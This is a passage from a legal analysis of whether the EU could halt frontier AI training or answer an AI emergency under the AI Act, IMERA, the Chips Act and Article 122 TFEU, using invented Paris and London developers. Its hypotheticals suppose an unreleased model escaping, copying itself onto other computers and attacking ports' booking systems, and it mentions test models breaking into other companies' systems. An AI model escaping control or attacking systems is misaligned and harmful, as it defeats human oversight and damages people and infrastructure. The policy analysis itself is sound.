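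This is the Commission's better argument for a model that a company plans to release, because it rests on the wording of Articles and not only on a recital. It is weaker for a model the company plans to keep in-house. In its questions and answers, the Commission applies these early duties to models "intended for" the market. A developer that never plans a release could reply that it will never be a provider, and a developer that has not decided could delay the decision. Article 52 also only requires the company to notify the Commission, not to get its approval, so training can continue while officials read the notice.

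Academic and legal commentators have not settled the matter either. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that developers may not have to report future incidents.

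For the invented Paris company, the competing readings lead to these results:

| What the Paris company does | Pistillo | Commission | Developer's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains a new model that it plans to sell | Mostly outside the Act until deployment | Duties to notify and assess risks already apply | Outside until release, apart perhaps from the notice |
| Uses an unreleased model to build its next product | Covered | Probably covered, if the model has systemic risk | Outside, as research before release |
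| Trains a small model only to study AI safety | Outside | Probably outside | Outside |

The Commission would find it harder to apply the Act to the London laboratory. Pistillo's main argument works only if the company supplies the system for its own use in the EU, which it doesn't do if only staff in London and California use it. The Act also covers foreign companies whose AI systems produce output that people use in the EU, so it might apply if the company sends the model's research results to a colleague in Munich, though the company could stop sending them.

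### Could "mitigation" mean a halt?

Even if the Commission established that the Act covers the Paris company's unreleased model, most of what it could request under Article 93 would concern the market. A withdrawal stops a product from reaching more customers. A recall, as the Act defines it, can also involve disabling a system that a provider has made available to "deployers", the organisations that use it. Pistillo argues that a developer using its own system is a deployer. If so, the Commission might be able to recall a system from the company's own researchers. But the Act defines recall only for AI systems, and a court might not apply the same definition to models.

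The Commission has more room to act through mitigation measures, because the Act does not define them. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice promise to continue developing or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral are among the Code's signatories, according to Arab 48. The Commission could argue that these companies have already accepted a pause in training as a proper response to excessive risk, and request one on that basis. It could also request particular safety tests. Because the Commission could fine a company that refused, a request to pause would work much like a halt order, and a request for tests much like a direction.

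The Commission would first have to evaluate the model and find a serious and substantiated concern. It would also have to show that a pause was proportionate. No court has yet ruled on how far "mitigation measures" can go. If the courts limited these measures to models already on the market, the EU would need to amend the Act or pass a new law to stop a release, perhaps under the emergency provision in Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

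### Pressure through an older model

Each of the two invented companies sells an older model in the EU. The Act clearly covers these older models, although those on the market before 2 August 2025 need not comply until 2 August 2027. The Commission could threaten to seek the older model's withdrawal unless the company stopped its unreleased work.

This would be lawful only if the older model gave the Commission a reason to act. If that model were dangerous, or the company had neglected its duties, the Commission could start a case and the company might offer wider commitments to end it. A withdrawal would be hard to justify as "necessary and appropriate" if the older model were harmless. The EU courts can also annul a decision for misuse of powers, which means using a power for a purpose other than its legal one.

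The Commission would have a firmer link if the Paris company had made its unreleased model by training the older one further. The Commission regards different stages of development as one model, so it could argue that the two are the same model, which has been on the market all along. The company would then find it difficult to invoke the exclusions for research before release. If the company had started again with a new pre-training run, the unreleased model would be a new one and the argument would fail. The result could therefore depend on an engineering decision that outsiders cannot see, though the Commission could use Article 91 to ask the company about it.

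Like any order restricting a product's sale, withdrawal would cost the company sales but would not stop its research. Action against an American developer could also be politically damaging, since Bloomberg noted that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US companies.

The Commission can impose a fine within five years of the conduct it punishes, and each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. A company that released a model in 2028 could therefore be fined for how it assessed the model's risks in 2026. The risk of a fine gives developers a reason to take care during research, but it would not stop a training run that officials feared today.

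### AI systems and national authorities

National authorities have more direct powers over AI systems than the Commission has over models. If a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and breaks the Act, they can require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company fails to act, they can provisionally ban anyone from selling it or putting it into service in their country.

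However, most of frontier developers' own systems are outside these authorities' control. According to Mondaq, the AI Office supervises any system built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. The AI Office would therefore supervise the Paris company's in-house coding agent. A French authority enforcing the Act could act against another firm's product built on the Paris company's model, such as recruitment software, but that would not affect research on the model itself.

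## What can the EU order in an internal market emergency or a chip supply crisis?

The EU has two general laws for crises in which goods or services run short, both passed after the Covid-19 pandemic. The *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* (2024), known as IMERA, has applied since 29 May 2026 and covers most of the economy. The Chips Act has been in force since September 2023 and covers semiconductors, which IMERA leaves out.

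Under both laws the Commission tries to get scarce supplies to the people who need them. It can ask most firms to put emergency customers first, and can order certain chip factories to do so. It cannot use either law to halt a frontier developer's research. The laws could still matter in an AI emergency, because an attack by an AI system could interrupt supplies and because developers need chips.

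### From planning to emergency

IMERA has three stages. The contingency stage is permanent. During this stage, the Commission trains officials and, at least once every two years, runs a stress test that simulates a crisis. Each member state must alert the Commission and the other states to incidents that significantly disrupt the internal market or could do so. This duty falls on governments, so IMERA does not require developers to report anything.

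The Commission can also help companies draw up voluntary crisis protocols, which set out in advance what each participant will do in an emergency. Developers and cloud companies could perhaps use one to agree on when they would shut down their AI agents after a serious attack. But IMERA provides no fine for a company that joins a protocol and then breaks it.

Vigilance mode applies when there is a threat of a crisis that could become an internal market emergency within six months. National authorities then monitor the supply of goods and services that the EU has listed as critically important. They can ask firms for information, but firms do not have to provide it.

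Emergency mode is for a crisis that has already begun. Article 3 defines a crisis as an "exceptional, unexpected and sudden" event, natural or man-made, of extraordinary nature and scale. The event must have or be capable of having a severe negative impact on the internal market, and it must disrupt supply chains or the free movement of goods, services and people. Emergency mode also requires the disruption to be severe. If the disruption affects only supply chains, member states must have responded with conflicting national measures or be likely to do so.

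Only the Council, in which ministers from the member states vote, can activate vigilance or emergency mode. The Commission proposes activation after hearing from a board of national representatives. Under the treaties' default voting rule, approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so one government could not block the proposal alone. Each activation lasts up to six months, and the Council can renew it. The Council can also activate emergency mode without a period of vigilance first.

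### What firms can refuse under IMERA

The Council can also list "crisis-relevant" goods and services when it declares an emergency. These must be indispensable to vital social functions or economic activities, and essential for responding to the crisis. The Commission needs this list before it can send firms formal requests.

The Commission first invites firms that supply the listed items to provide information voluntarily. If they don't, or if their answers are insufficient, it can adopt a formal decision addressed to each firm, with a deadline of up to 20 working days. The firm must answer or explain why it cannot, and may refuse if answering could significantly disrupt its operations. The Commission's 2022 proposal would have allowed it to fine firms that withheld information, but the adopted law does not.

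The Commission can ask only about production capacity, stocks, planned output over the next three months, and disruptions or shortages. These categories don't cover a developer's safety tests or training plans.

If a severe shortage persists and other measures have failed, the Commission can send a priority-rated request, which asks a firm in the EU to produce or supply listed goods ahead of its other commitments. The request must state that the firm is free to refuse. A firm that accepts receives a fair price, including compensation for the business it gives up, and is not liable to other customers for delays that the request makes necessary. If it accepts and then deliberately or through gross negligence fails to deliver, the Commission can fine it up to €100,000, or €25,000 for a small or medium-sized firm. The summary of IMERA on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, likewise describes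 the requests as ones firms can refuse, with fines only for those that accept and fail to deliver.

The Commission can also buy goods and services for two or more member states, or jointly with them. This gives it more bargaining power than a single state would have, but sellers can still refuse. It can activate faster approval procedures for emergency goods under 16 product safety laws, which do not include the AI Act.

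IMERA places firmer limits on governments than on firms. During an emergency, member states may not ban exports of listed goods or services to other EU countries, restrict cross-border services in ways that cause shortages of listed items, or adopt emergency measures with no time limit. They also may not stop business travel connected with the research, development or production of listed goods.

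IMERA does not apply to:

- semiconductors, which the Chips Act covers;
- electricity and other energy products;
- financial services, including banking, insurance and payments;
- defence products;
- medicines, medical devices and certain other medical supplies, although the rules on free movement still protect trade in them.

It also leaves the member states' responsibility for national security untouched.

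### The Chips Act's crisis stage

The Chips Act gives the Commission stronger powers over a smaller group of firms. Under Article 23, a semiconductor crisis exists only if serious disruptions to supply or trade cause significant shortages of chips or the materials for making them. The shortages must also prevent the supply, repair or maintenance of essential products used in critical sectors, badly enough to seriously harm those sectors. The legislature had in mind cases such as a hospital that cannot repair its scanners because a chip is unavailable.

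The Act lists 13 critical sectors, including health, energy, transport, defence and digital infrastructure. If the Commission has concrete and reliable evidence of a crisis, it can propose that the Council activate the crisis stage. The Council can do so by qualified majority for up to 12 months, and can extend the period.

Article 25 then allows the Commission to demand information from firms in the semiconductor supply chain about what they can produce and what is disrupting their production. A firm can be fined up to €300,000 if it misses the deadline or gives misleading answers, either deliberately or through gross negligence. Most AI developers are not covered because they only use chips. A company that also designs them, as Google does, might be covered, but the Commission could ask it only about production.

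Article 26 creates the priority-rated order, which is compulsory, unlike a request under IMERA. It applies to chip factories that the Commission has granted the status of "integrated production facility" or "open EU foundry", which brings benefits such as faster permits. It also applies to chip firms that agreed to accept such orders as a condition of public support.

If a foreign government requires a chip firm in the EU to prioritise certain customers, as the United States can under its Defense Production Act, the firm must tell the Commission or risk a fine of up to €150,000. If the foreign demand significantly affects critical sectors in the EU, the Commission can issue its own order to the firm.

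The Commission may issue a priority-rated order only as a last resort, and must first hear the factory's views on whether the order is feasible. The order cannot require products the factory is unable to make, or impose an unreasonable economic burden on it. The customer must belong to a critical sector or supply one, and must have taken its own precautions against the shortage.

A factory that disobeys an order can face a penalty of up to 1.5% of its daily turnover for each working day, or €150,000 a day for a firm with a daily turnover of €10 million. Over a full year, the maximum penalty would come to about 1% of annual turnover. The AI Act's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose AI models is 3%.

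Article 27 allows the Commission to buy chips on behalf of member states if at least two ask it to. The Commission can also pay for the production or development of chips in return for a priority right to the results. As under IMERA, it can buy only from willing sellers.

| | IMERA | Chips Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Severe disruption of free movement or supply chains | Chip shortages that seriously harm critical sectors |
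| Duration | Up to 6 months, renewable | Up to 12 months, renewable |
| Information | Firms must answer or explain why they can't; no fine | Firms in the chip supply chain must answer; fine of up to €300,000 |
| Priority supply | Firms may refuse; fine of up to €100,000 for accepting and then failing to deliver | Certain chip factories must comply; penalty of up to 1.5% of daily turnover per working day |
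| Purchasing | Through contracts with willing sellers | Through contracts with willing sellers |

### Has the EU used either law?

The Council appears not to have activated either law by early December 2026, when IMERA had applied for only about six months. A plausible occasion to activate the Chips Act came in late 2025, when carmakers ran short of chips in the dispute that followed the Dutch government's intervention at the chipmaker Nexperia. However, the Act lists transport but not car manufacturing as a critical sector, so the Commission might have struggled to show that the shortage met the legal test.

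In June 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the Chips Act with *Chips Act 2.0* (2026). The proposal followed an evaluation which found that the EU still knew too little about chip supply chains to prepare well for a crisis. The data was fragmented, and companies considered much of it sensitive.

The proposal keeps a crisis stage but would let the Commission request information earlier, after an alert about supply. Companies could also set up a shared platform that pools aggregated information about their supply chains and leaves out anything commercially sensitive. Companies that joined would no longer have to answer the Commission's individual requests. The Commission might therefore learn of a shortage sooner but receive less detail about particular firms. The platform would be unlikely to show how many chips a single AI developer had bought.

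Alongside the new law, the Commission plans to publish a blueprint for managing chip crises by mid-2027. It would draw on a 2025 exercise in which the Commission and member states simulated a supply disruption. The 2023 Act continues to apply until Parliament and the Council adopt the replacement.

### A dangerous model, but no shortage

Suppose tests convince officials that the Paris company's unreleased model is dangerous. The model is still inside the company, goods are crossing borders normally and chip factories are meeting their orders.

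Emergency mode under IMERA is unavailable because nothing has disrupted free movement or supply chains. Vigilance mode is easier to argue for, since it requires only the threat of a crisis. The Commission would have to persuade the Council that the model could cause an internal market emergency within six months, perhaps by arguing that it might escape and attack other companies' systems.

The company could object that a crisis must be "unexpected", and that this one was not because the UK's AISI and others had publicly warned of this sort of danger. That objection is probably weak, because scientists had warned of a pandemic long before 2020 and the legislature clearly meant IMERA to cover another one. An attack could be unexpected in its timing and form even if experts had foreseen the general risk. The word "sudden" would be harder to apply to a danger that builds up over months as automated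 research speeds up.

Even if the Council agreed to activate vigilance mode, the Paris company could continue training the model. National authorities could check supplies of network equipment that Europe might need after an attack, and the Commission could buy some of it in advance for the member states.

Declaring a full emergency on the same facts would not help either. The Council lists goods and services because people need more of them, but the aim here is to stop an activity. The Commission could not use an information request to obtain the model's test results, and IMERA contains no power to prohibit research.

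The Chips Act would be ruled out at an even earlier step. The Commission convenes its board of national chip officials when it learns of a threat to the supply of semiconductors, and the dangerous model does not threaten that supply. Even if the board met, the Commission could not propose the crisis stage, because there would be no shortage.

### An attack on cross-border services

Suppose the model escapes and attacks the booking systems that ports and haulage companies use in several countries. Lorries cannot collect their loads, and some governments start blocking network connections from neighbouring states to protect their own systems.

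The cyberattack could meet IMERA's test because it has disrupted the movement of goods and services, and governments are reacting in conflicting ways. Recital 7 gives large-scale cyberattacks as an example, alongside forest fires and earthquakes. The Council could activate emergency mode and list replacement servers, network equipment and emergency repair services as crisis-relevant.

The Commission could then ask equipment makers about their stocks and, if a severe shortage persisted, send them priority-rated requests. It could buy equipment for several countries at once. It could also buy services from cybersecurity firms, but it could not send them priority-rated requests, which cover only goods. A government that blocked its neighbours' networks might be breaking IMERA if the block caused a shortage of listed repair services. The government would probably reply that it was protecting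 national security, and the dispute could go to the Court of Justice.

If the attack hit banks, the Commission could not use IMERA to ask for more payment services, because it excludes financial services. But the exclusions concern the supplies the Commission can act on, and they probably do not prevent the Council from declaring an emergency when an attack on an excluded sector stops other trade.

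None of these measures would require the Paris company to switch off the model. If its older model were good at finding software flaws, the Council might list that kind of security service as crisis-relevant. The Commission could then ask the company, as a supplier, about disruptions to the service and offer to buy more of it. France could still order the company to halt its internal research if French law allowed it, since that would not restrict exports. An order that also cut off customers in other EU countries would be easier to challenge, because it could worsen a shortage of a listed service.

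The attack would activate the Chips Act only if it also caused a serious chip shortage. If it shut down several chip factories and hospitals could no longer get essential equipment repaired, the Council could declare the crisis stage. The Commission could then order factories still running to supply the makers of hospital equipment first. The developer whose model caused the damage would receive no order under the Act.

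### How well does IMERA fit a crisis unlike Covid-19?

When the European Union adopted IMERA, it said the law was meant for a wide range of crises because nobody could know which would come next. The law's definition of a crisis is broad, but its measures are largely designed for the problems of early 2020, when governments responded to the pandemic by closing borders and competing for masks. Several rules address those problems directly, including the bans on export restrictions between member states and the protection for people trying to return home.

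Supplying more masks helped in the pandemic, but the most urgent need in an AI emergency might be for one company to stop doing something, which extra supplies would not achieve. IMERA's deadlines might also be too long for officials. For example, firms can have up to 20 working days to answer a request for information, and a model that was improving its successor could change a good deal in that time.

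IMERA's design may be partly explained by its legal basis in treaty articles about free movement and the internal market. A power to halt research for safety reasons would have been harder to justify under those articles, although the AI Act shows that the EU can pursue safety aims through internal market rules.

IMERA could still help member states recover from an AI-driven attack. Hospitals and ports would need working equipment whatever had caused the damage, and joint purchasing could stop member states from bidding against one another for it. The model itself would have to be dealt with under another law.

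### Could a chip order divert hardware from a developer?

A priority-rated order can delay a factory's deliveries to its other customers. Suppose a European factory makes power chips for both medical scanners and data centres. During the crisis stage, the Commission could require the factory to fill the scanner maker's order first. The data-centre supplier would have to wait, and could not claim damages for a delay that the priority-rated order made necessary. An AI developer planning to use a new data centre might then get its computers later than expected.

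The Commission has little prospect of diverting the AI chips themselves in this way, because it could not order a factory outside the EU, such as one in Taiwan, to delay a shipment to an EU customer. The Commission puts the EU's share of world semiconductor production at less than 10%, and describes the EU as almost entirely dependent on the United States and Asia for the most advanced chips, including those for AI. European factories are stronger in simpler products such as power electronics, sensors and microcontrollers.

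The Commission also could not take chips that a developer had already installed. Priority-rated orders go to firms that make chips, and the Chips Act gives the Commission no power to seize equipment from firms that use them. IMERA excludes semiconductors, but the definition refers to materials and components, so complete servers may not be excluded. In an emergency, the Commission could perhaps ask a server manufacturer to supply hospitals before an AI company, but the manufacturer could refuse.

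The Commission might also offer to rent computing capacity from the Paris company, for example to run security tools for several governments. Such a contract would leave the company with fewer chips for its own research, but it could turn the offer down.

An order for chips must also help a critical sector obtain supplies it lacks. A court could annul the order as a misuse of powers if the Commission's real aim was to keep chips away from a developer. Digital infrastructure, which includes data centres and cloud services, is a critical sector, so an order could direct chips to the company that hosts a developer's computers.

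A delay in chip deliveries would affect a developer's plans for expansion more than its current work. The Paris company's training run would continue if it already had enough chips, but if it was waiting for more, it might train a smaller model or rent capacity elsewhere.

This could change if the EU began to make its own AI chips. Under the proposed Chips Act 2.0, the Commission wants to support a factory that can make the most advanced kinds, with pilot production possible between 2030 and 2033. If the final law kept priority-rated orders and applied them to that factory, the Commission could require it to supply critical sectors before AI developers, but only in a shortage.

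## Could EU governments pass a new emergency law under Article 122?

If the Commission proposed a law halting AI training and enough EU governments agreed, they could adopt it within weeks, without a vote in the European Parliament. They would have to use Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Since 2020 they have used it to borrow for the recovery from Covid-19, take a share of oil companies' profits and stop Russia from recovering its frozen reserves, but never to stop research. A halt would have a fair chance of surviving a court challenge if an AI system had already done serious economic damage. If the only evidence of danger was worrying safety tests, the courts would probably annul the law, though that might take several years.

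### What the two paragraphs allow

Article 122(1) lets the Council adopt "measures appropriate to the economic situation", acting "in a spirit of solidarity between Member States". The official text, EUR-Lex's *Article 122*, gives severe difficulties in the supply of certain products, "notably in the area of energy", as its one example of a situation that would justify such measures.

Article 122(2) only lets the Council grant financial assistance to a member state that is in difficulties, or seriously threatened with severe difficulties, because of a natural disaster or an exceptional occurrence beyond its control. If an AI-driven cyberattack crippled a small state's economy, the EU could lend to its government. The loan's conditions could in principle include tighter national rules on AI developers. But France is unlikely to need a loan when officials want to stop the Paris company.

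A halt would therefore have to be based on the first paragraph of Article 122. *‘Emergency Powers’ of the European Union* groups Article 122 with other emergency clauses in the treaties, but those concern capital movements, sudden arrivals of migrants and state aid.

### From proposal to law

The Commission must first propose a measure. The Council then votes by qualified majority, as it does to activate IMERA. It takes at least four states to block a proposal, so France could not protect the Paris company even with the help of Germany and Italy. Ministers can change the Commission's text only if they all agree, according to *Article 122 TFEU as a Legal Basis for Energy Emergency Measures*, an analysis by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. In practice, they negotiate with the Commission until it makes the changes.

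Governments cannot pass an Article 122 law without the Commission. In August 2026 six countries, including Germany, Italy and Spain, called for an EU framework for taxing oil companies' exceptional profits. The Commission replied that such taxes were a matter for national governments (de Briant, 2026, *EU Commission points to national powers*). Dan Jørgensen, the energy commissioner, was still defending that position in October, according to Gândul's *UE dă undă verde taxării „superprofiturilor” din energie*. A group of governments that wanted to halt AI training could meet the same refusal.

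Parliament does not vote on Article 122 measures, but under a rule it adopted in 2024, its president asks the Commission's president to explain to members why a proposal relies on the article. Parliament's legal affairs committee then checks whether that legal basis is appropriate, and Parliament can sue if it disagrees. A budget procedure lasting up to two months also applies, but only to proposals with an appreciable effect on EU spending. A halt order would cost the EU little, so this procedure probably would not delay it.

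### What earlier measures required of companies

An earlier version of Article 122 appeared in the 1957 treaty. *Legal bases in Article 122 TFEU* (Mańko, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, counts 137 acts that the Council had adopted under that version by 2010, on subjects such as farming, fishing and energy. The Article 122 measures adopted since 2020 are larger, and some bind companies directly.

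| Measure | Regulation | Proposal and adoption | What companies had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURE job-protection loans | 2020/672 | 2 April to 19 May 2020 | Nothing |
| Gas demand reduction | 2022/1369 | 20 July to 5 August 2022 | Nothing directly; governments chose how to save gas |
| Electricity revenue cap and fossil-fuel levy | 2022/1854 | 14 September to 6 October 2022 | Hand over some revenue or profit |
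| Joint gas purchasing | 2022/2576 | 18 October to 19 December 2022 | Submit part of their demand to a common pool |
| Gas price limit | 2022/2578 | 22 November to 22 December 2022 | Stop trading above a set price, if the limit came into effect |
| SAFE defence loans | 2025/1106 | 19 March to 27 May 2025 | Nothing, unless they wanted SAFE-funded contracts |
| Ban on returning Russian reserves | 2025/2600 | 3 to 12 December 2025 | Refuse to transfer the money to Russia |

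Through SURE, the EU lent about €98 billion to 19 member states, which used the money to support the wages of people whose work had stopped during the pandemic. SURE is a weak precedent for a halt because the EU gave employers no instructions.

The gas regulation set a voluntary target for each member state to cut its gas consumption by 15% over the following winter. The Council could have made the target binding by declaring an alert, but national governments would still have decided which factories or offices had to use less. A similar AI regulation might require France to reduce the computing power used for frontier training and let French ministers decide how.

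Regulation 2022/1854 capped the revenue that many electricity producers could keep at €180 per megawatt-hour from December 2022 to June 2023. *The Uncertainty Regarding the Price Cap Levy of Regulation 2022/1854* (Vovk, 2026) gives the example of a wind farm that sold electricity at €300 per megawatt-hour, kept €180 and owed the government the remaining €120. The regulation also made oil, gas, coal and refining companies pay at least 33% of their surplus profits for 2022, 2023 or both. Surplus profits were any profits more than 20% above the company's average for 2018 to 2021. Germany collected almost €2 billion for 2022 and about €465 million for 2023, according to taz's *Klage von Energiekonzernen*.

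None of this stopped a power station or a refinery from operating. Under joint purchasing, companies had to submit some of their demand for gas to a common pool so that suppliers could bid to meet it, but they did not have to buy.

The gas price limit was a prohibition. If the European price had stayed above €180 per megawatt-hour for three working days, and well above world prices, exchanges would have had to refuse higher bids and traders to stop making them. Prices never rose high enough to trigger it.

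SAFE offers member states €150 billion in loans for defence equipment. The loans come with conditions, such as a requirement that most of the equipment's value come from Europe, but a manufacturer that doesn't want the business can ignore them.

The Russian case is the closest precedent for a halt. About €210 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves were in the EU, most of them at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks. The EU had frozen them through sanctions that all member states had to renew every six months, so a veto by Hungary or Slovakia could have released them. In December 2025 the Council used Article 122 to ban anyone from transferring the reserves back to Russia. Hungary and Slovakia voted against the ban but could not block it. The ban has no fixed end date and is as much about security as the economy. The Council argued that returning the money would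 help Russia continue the war and so cause serious economic difficulties in the EU.

The comparison has limits because the ban concerned money, which is an economic matter on any view, and mostly prolonged an existing freeze. A halt order would stop work that had been lawful until then.

### The court cases

The Court of Justice has rarely ruled on the scope of Article 122. In *Pringle* (2012), an Irish member of parliament challenged the treaty that created the euro area's bailout fund. The Court held that Article 122(1) could not support financial aid to states that were struggling to borrow. It also remarked that Article 122(2) allowed the EU to give occasional aid of this kind. Neither point has much to do with what the Council may demand of companies. A line of cases from the 1970s is more useful to the Council. Mańko quotes the Court's view that the article's predecessor gave ministers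 "a wide power of discretion".

The 2022 levy has produced the most relevant litigation. Energy companies challenged it in Belgium, Ireland and Italy, and courts there asked the Court of Justice whether the regulation was valid. On 22 October 2026 Athanasios Rantos, an advocate general who advises the Court, concluded that it was valid. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Rantos* (2026), he considered the levy an urgent, temporary and proportionate economic measure that eased the effects of the energy crisis through a coordinated effort by the member states. He also found that it did not harmonise taxes, which would have required a unanimous vote. His opinion does not bind the judges, though taz notes that they often follow such opinions. The judges have begun deliberating but have not set a date for a judgment.

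The Court has ruled on the cap on electricity revenues twice, in December 2025 and January 2026, but only on how states applied it. It accepted that Belgium could estimate producers' revenues, as long as the estimates were realistic, and that Italy could set a lower cap than the EU's. Olivo (2026) reported in *Belgian Energy Revenue Cap Is Lawful, EU Court Adviser Says* that in July 2026 Rantos backed Belgium's lower cap too. Other companies have asked the General Court, the EU's lower court, to annul parts of the regulation, arguing that Article 122 gave the Council no power to adopt it. Vovk described those cases as still pending in February 2026.

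Parliament's lawsuit over SAFE could matter more for AI. Parliament objects to the use of Article 122, which excluded it from the decision. Its legal affairs committee recommended going to court by 20 votes to none, with three abstentions, according to Eunews. Parliament announced the case, C-560/25, on 20 August 2025 and asked the judges to leave SAFE in effect until they had ruled. Eunews reported that the Commission calls Article 122 the "sole and appropriate legal basis". The case appears to be undecided as of early December 2026.

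Critics of SAFE, including in an article on the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog (2025), argue that the Council used an emergency power to reshape Europe's defence industry for the long term. Finabel (2026), an organisation for cooperation between European armies, compares Article 122 with Article 173, the treaty's ordinary basis for industrial policy. If the Court annuls SAFE because the Council should have used the ordinary route, AI developers will be able to make the same argument against a halt.

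### What a halt regulation could contain

The Commission's best draft would be short. For six months, no company could run a training computation above a set size in the EU, or use an unreleased model to automate AI research there, without the Commission's permission. National authorities would inspect data centres and impose fines. As well as halting this work, the regulation could require developers to run certain safety tests.

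A regulation under Article 122 would bind the Paris company immediately, because EU regulations apply to companies without national laws to implement them. It would affect the London laboratory only if the American parent used computers or staff in the EU.

The draft would have a considerable advantage over the AI Act because the Council could use it to halt research before release, which the Act exempts. Mańko points out that measures under Article 122 rank alongside ordinary EU legislation, so a court cannot annul one merely because it conflicts with an existing law. The Paris company therefore could not defeat the halt by relying on the Act's exemptions.

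Ministers would defend the law on its merits by pointing first to the damage that an uncontrolled model could do to payment systems, ports and electricity supplies in several countries. They would argue that nobody could reliably recall such a model once it had copied itself onto other people's computers, so governments had to act before it escaped. They would add that a halt in one member state would be of little use if developers could rent chips in another.

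Most of this would persuade someone who already believed that the danger was near. The legal difficulty is whether it describes an economic problem.

### Is loss of control an "economic situation"?

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct an AI system or shut it down. The most obvious dangers are harm to people and to public security. But Article 122 is in the treaty's chapter on economic policy, and the Council's lawyers took the view in 2020 that measures under it must be economic.

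The head of the Commission's legal service, writing privately and cited by Mańko, reads Article 122 more broadly and thinks it can cover non-economic measures with significant economic consequences. A training halt would have such consequences, because it would idle expensive chips, delay products and perhaps drive investors away. *EU Emergency* (Calleja, Rusche and Shipley, 2024) examines the limits of the article.

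However, this reading has become harder to defend. On 12 November 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected seven actions that Poland had brought against EU climate laws. Poland argued that the laws needed a unanimous vote because they were mainly about taxation or affected the structure of its energy supply. In *Treibhausgasemissionen* (2026), the Court held that judges must identify a law's legal basis from objective factors, in particular its aim and content. Its likely effects do not count, because any forecast of them is speculative. By that reasoning, a law that stops AI training for safety reasons is a safety law, however much money it costs.

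The regulation's real aim would therefore have to be preventing economic damage, and its text would have to fit that aim. A halt that covered only models able to attack banks, power grids or transport systems would be easier to defend than one covering every model above a certain size. Adding the word "economic" to the preamble of a general ban on dangerous research would not be enough. But training a commercial model is an economic activity, and the Council could reasonably say it was regulating an industry whose failure would hurt all the others.

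Commentators also disagree about whether Article 122(1) requires a crisis. Its wording does not, and one scholar whom Mańko cites thinks an economic situation that "risks becoming" problematic is enough. The Council's lawyers read Article 122's two paragraphs together and infer that the first also requires an emergency. The Council acted early on gas when it adopted the savings target in August 2022, months before the winter. But Russia had already cut its deliveries by then, and officials could compare the gas in storage with what households and factories normally burned. They have no comparable way to estimate the economic loss from an AI model's escape before it happens.

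An incident would change this. If a model from the Paris company had already stopped lorries at several ports, the economic difficulties would be visible and the Council could show that they came from a particular kind of AI work. A pause on that work would then resemble the 2022 energy measures, which also responded to a visible crisis. Two of the summer's incidents, in which test models broke into other companies' systems, prove that an escape is possible, but neither caused damage on that scale.

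### Supply and solidarity

The Council would not need a shortage to use Article 122. The words "in particular" show that problems with the supply of products are only an example. The Council has used the article in other situations several times, including to ban the return of Russia's reserves. The Council's lawyers still think the example shows how serious a situation must be. On that view, something comparable to a severe energy shortage might justify a halt, but a modest rise in cybercrime would not.

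The Council would be mistaken to invent a supply problem to justify a halt. For example, it might present the halt as a way to save electricity, since AI data centres compete with other users for power. The Paris company could then point out that the regulation stopped AI training but let an equally large data centre keep streaming films.

The reference to solidarity in Article 122 obliges the Council to weigh the interests of the states affected, according to sources Mańko cites. The Court has likewise turned energy solidarity into a principle that EU institutions and member states must respect, as Bergström describes in *EU Rulemaking in Response to Crisis*. In 2021 it upheld the annulment of a Commission decision that had let the Russian company Gazprom use more of a German gas pipeline, because the Commission had not considered the effects on Poland.

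All 27 states could suffer from a model trained in one of them, which is a good reason for a common halt, but the burden would be very uneven. France has the EU's most capable developer, and a few other countries have large AI data centres under construction, while many states would give up almost nothing. In 2022 Spain and Portugal, which bought little Russian gas, objected to saving gas for the benefit of countries that had depended on it, and the final regulation included exceptions that reduced the burden on states poorly connected to other EU gas networks. France could ask for similar concessions, such as permission to continue training smaller models or a share of EU funds to cover its losses. If ministers outvoted France without considering such requests, the French developer would have a stronger case against the halt.

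### How long could a halt last?

The Council's lawyers consider that measures under Article 122(1) must be temporary. Most of the energy measures had end dates. The gas target, for example, was due to last a year, and the Council extended it to March 2024.

A six-month halt would fit this pattern, but the danger might not pass in six months. An energy crisis eases when new supplies arrive or the weather improves. Loss of control would remain possible until researchers found better ways to supervise AI systems, and a halt might slow that work if it covered the training runs they needed for experiments. With each renewal, the measure would look less like an emergency response and more like permanent AI policy.

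Two earlier measures show ways around a fixed time limit. The ban on returning Russian reserves ends when certain conditions are met rather than on a set date. A halt to work on an AI model could likewise last until independent evaluators had tested the model and found its safeguards adequate. The Council could also pass a permanent law with emergency powers that apply only when it activates them in a crisis. Regulation 2022/2372, for example, lets the Council activate special rules on medical supplies during a health emergency. The regulation remains in force, but its emergency powers expire unless the Council renews them. In a study published by the European Parliament, Chamon (2023) treats examples like this one as a reason to be cautious about claims that every Article 122 measure must be temporary.

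A dormant halt power would be the more useful of the two, because ministers could settle the technical definitions in advance and activate the power within days of an incident. But it would also be more vulnerable in court. If the Council had time to write a standing law before any crisis, Parliament could argue that it should have had a vote.

### The ordinary alternatives

Article 122(1) applies "without prejudice" to the other procedures in the treaties. Lawyers disagree about what this means. On the narrowest reading, the Council may use Article 122 only when the ordinary procedure would be too slow. Chamon's study found the Council's recent uses of the article "legally defensible" but concluded that the Council had paid too little attention to the words "without prejudice".

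The ordinary route for AI legislation is Article 114, the internal market article behind the AI Act. It would suit a power to halt training if member states had begun to adopt conflicting restrictions on training or were likely to. The Court accepted in 2014 that a law under Article 114 could let the EU's securities regulator ban short selling in an emergency, so the article can support orders that bind private firms. A lasting power to halt training would therefore be safer under Article 114 than under Article 122, though it would need Parliament's agreement and probably many months of negotiation. Article 352 lets the EU act where the treaties set an objective but provide no specific power. Using it would avoid the argument over whether a safety measure is economic, but would require Parliament's consent and the agreement of every government in the Council. Germany's representative also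 cannot agree unless the German parliament passes a law allowing it. Even if every government were willing, the process might take too long.

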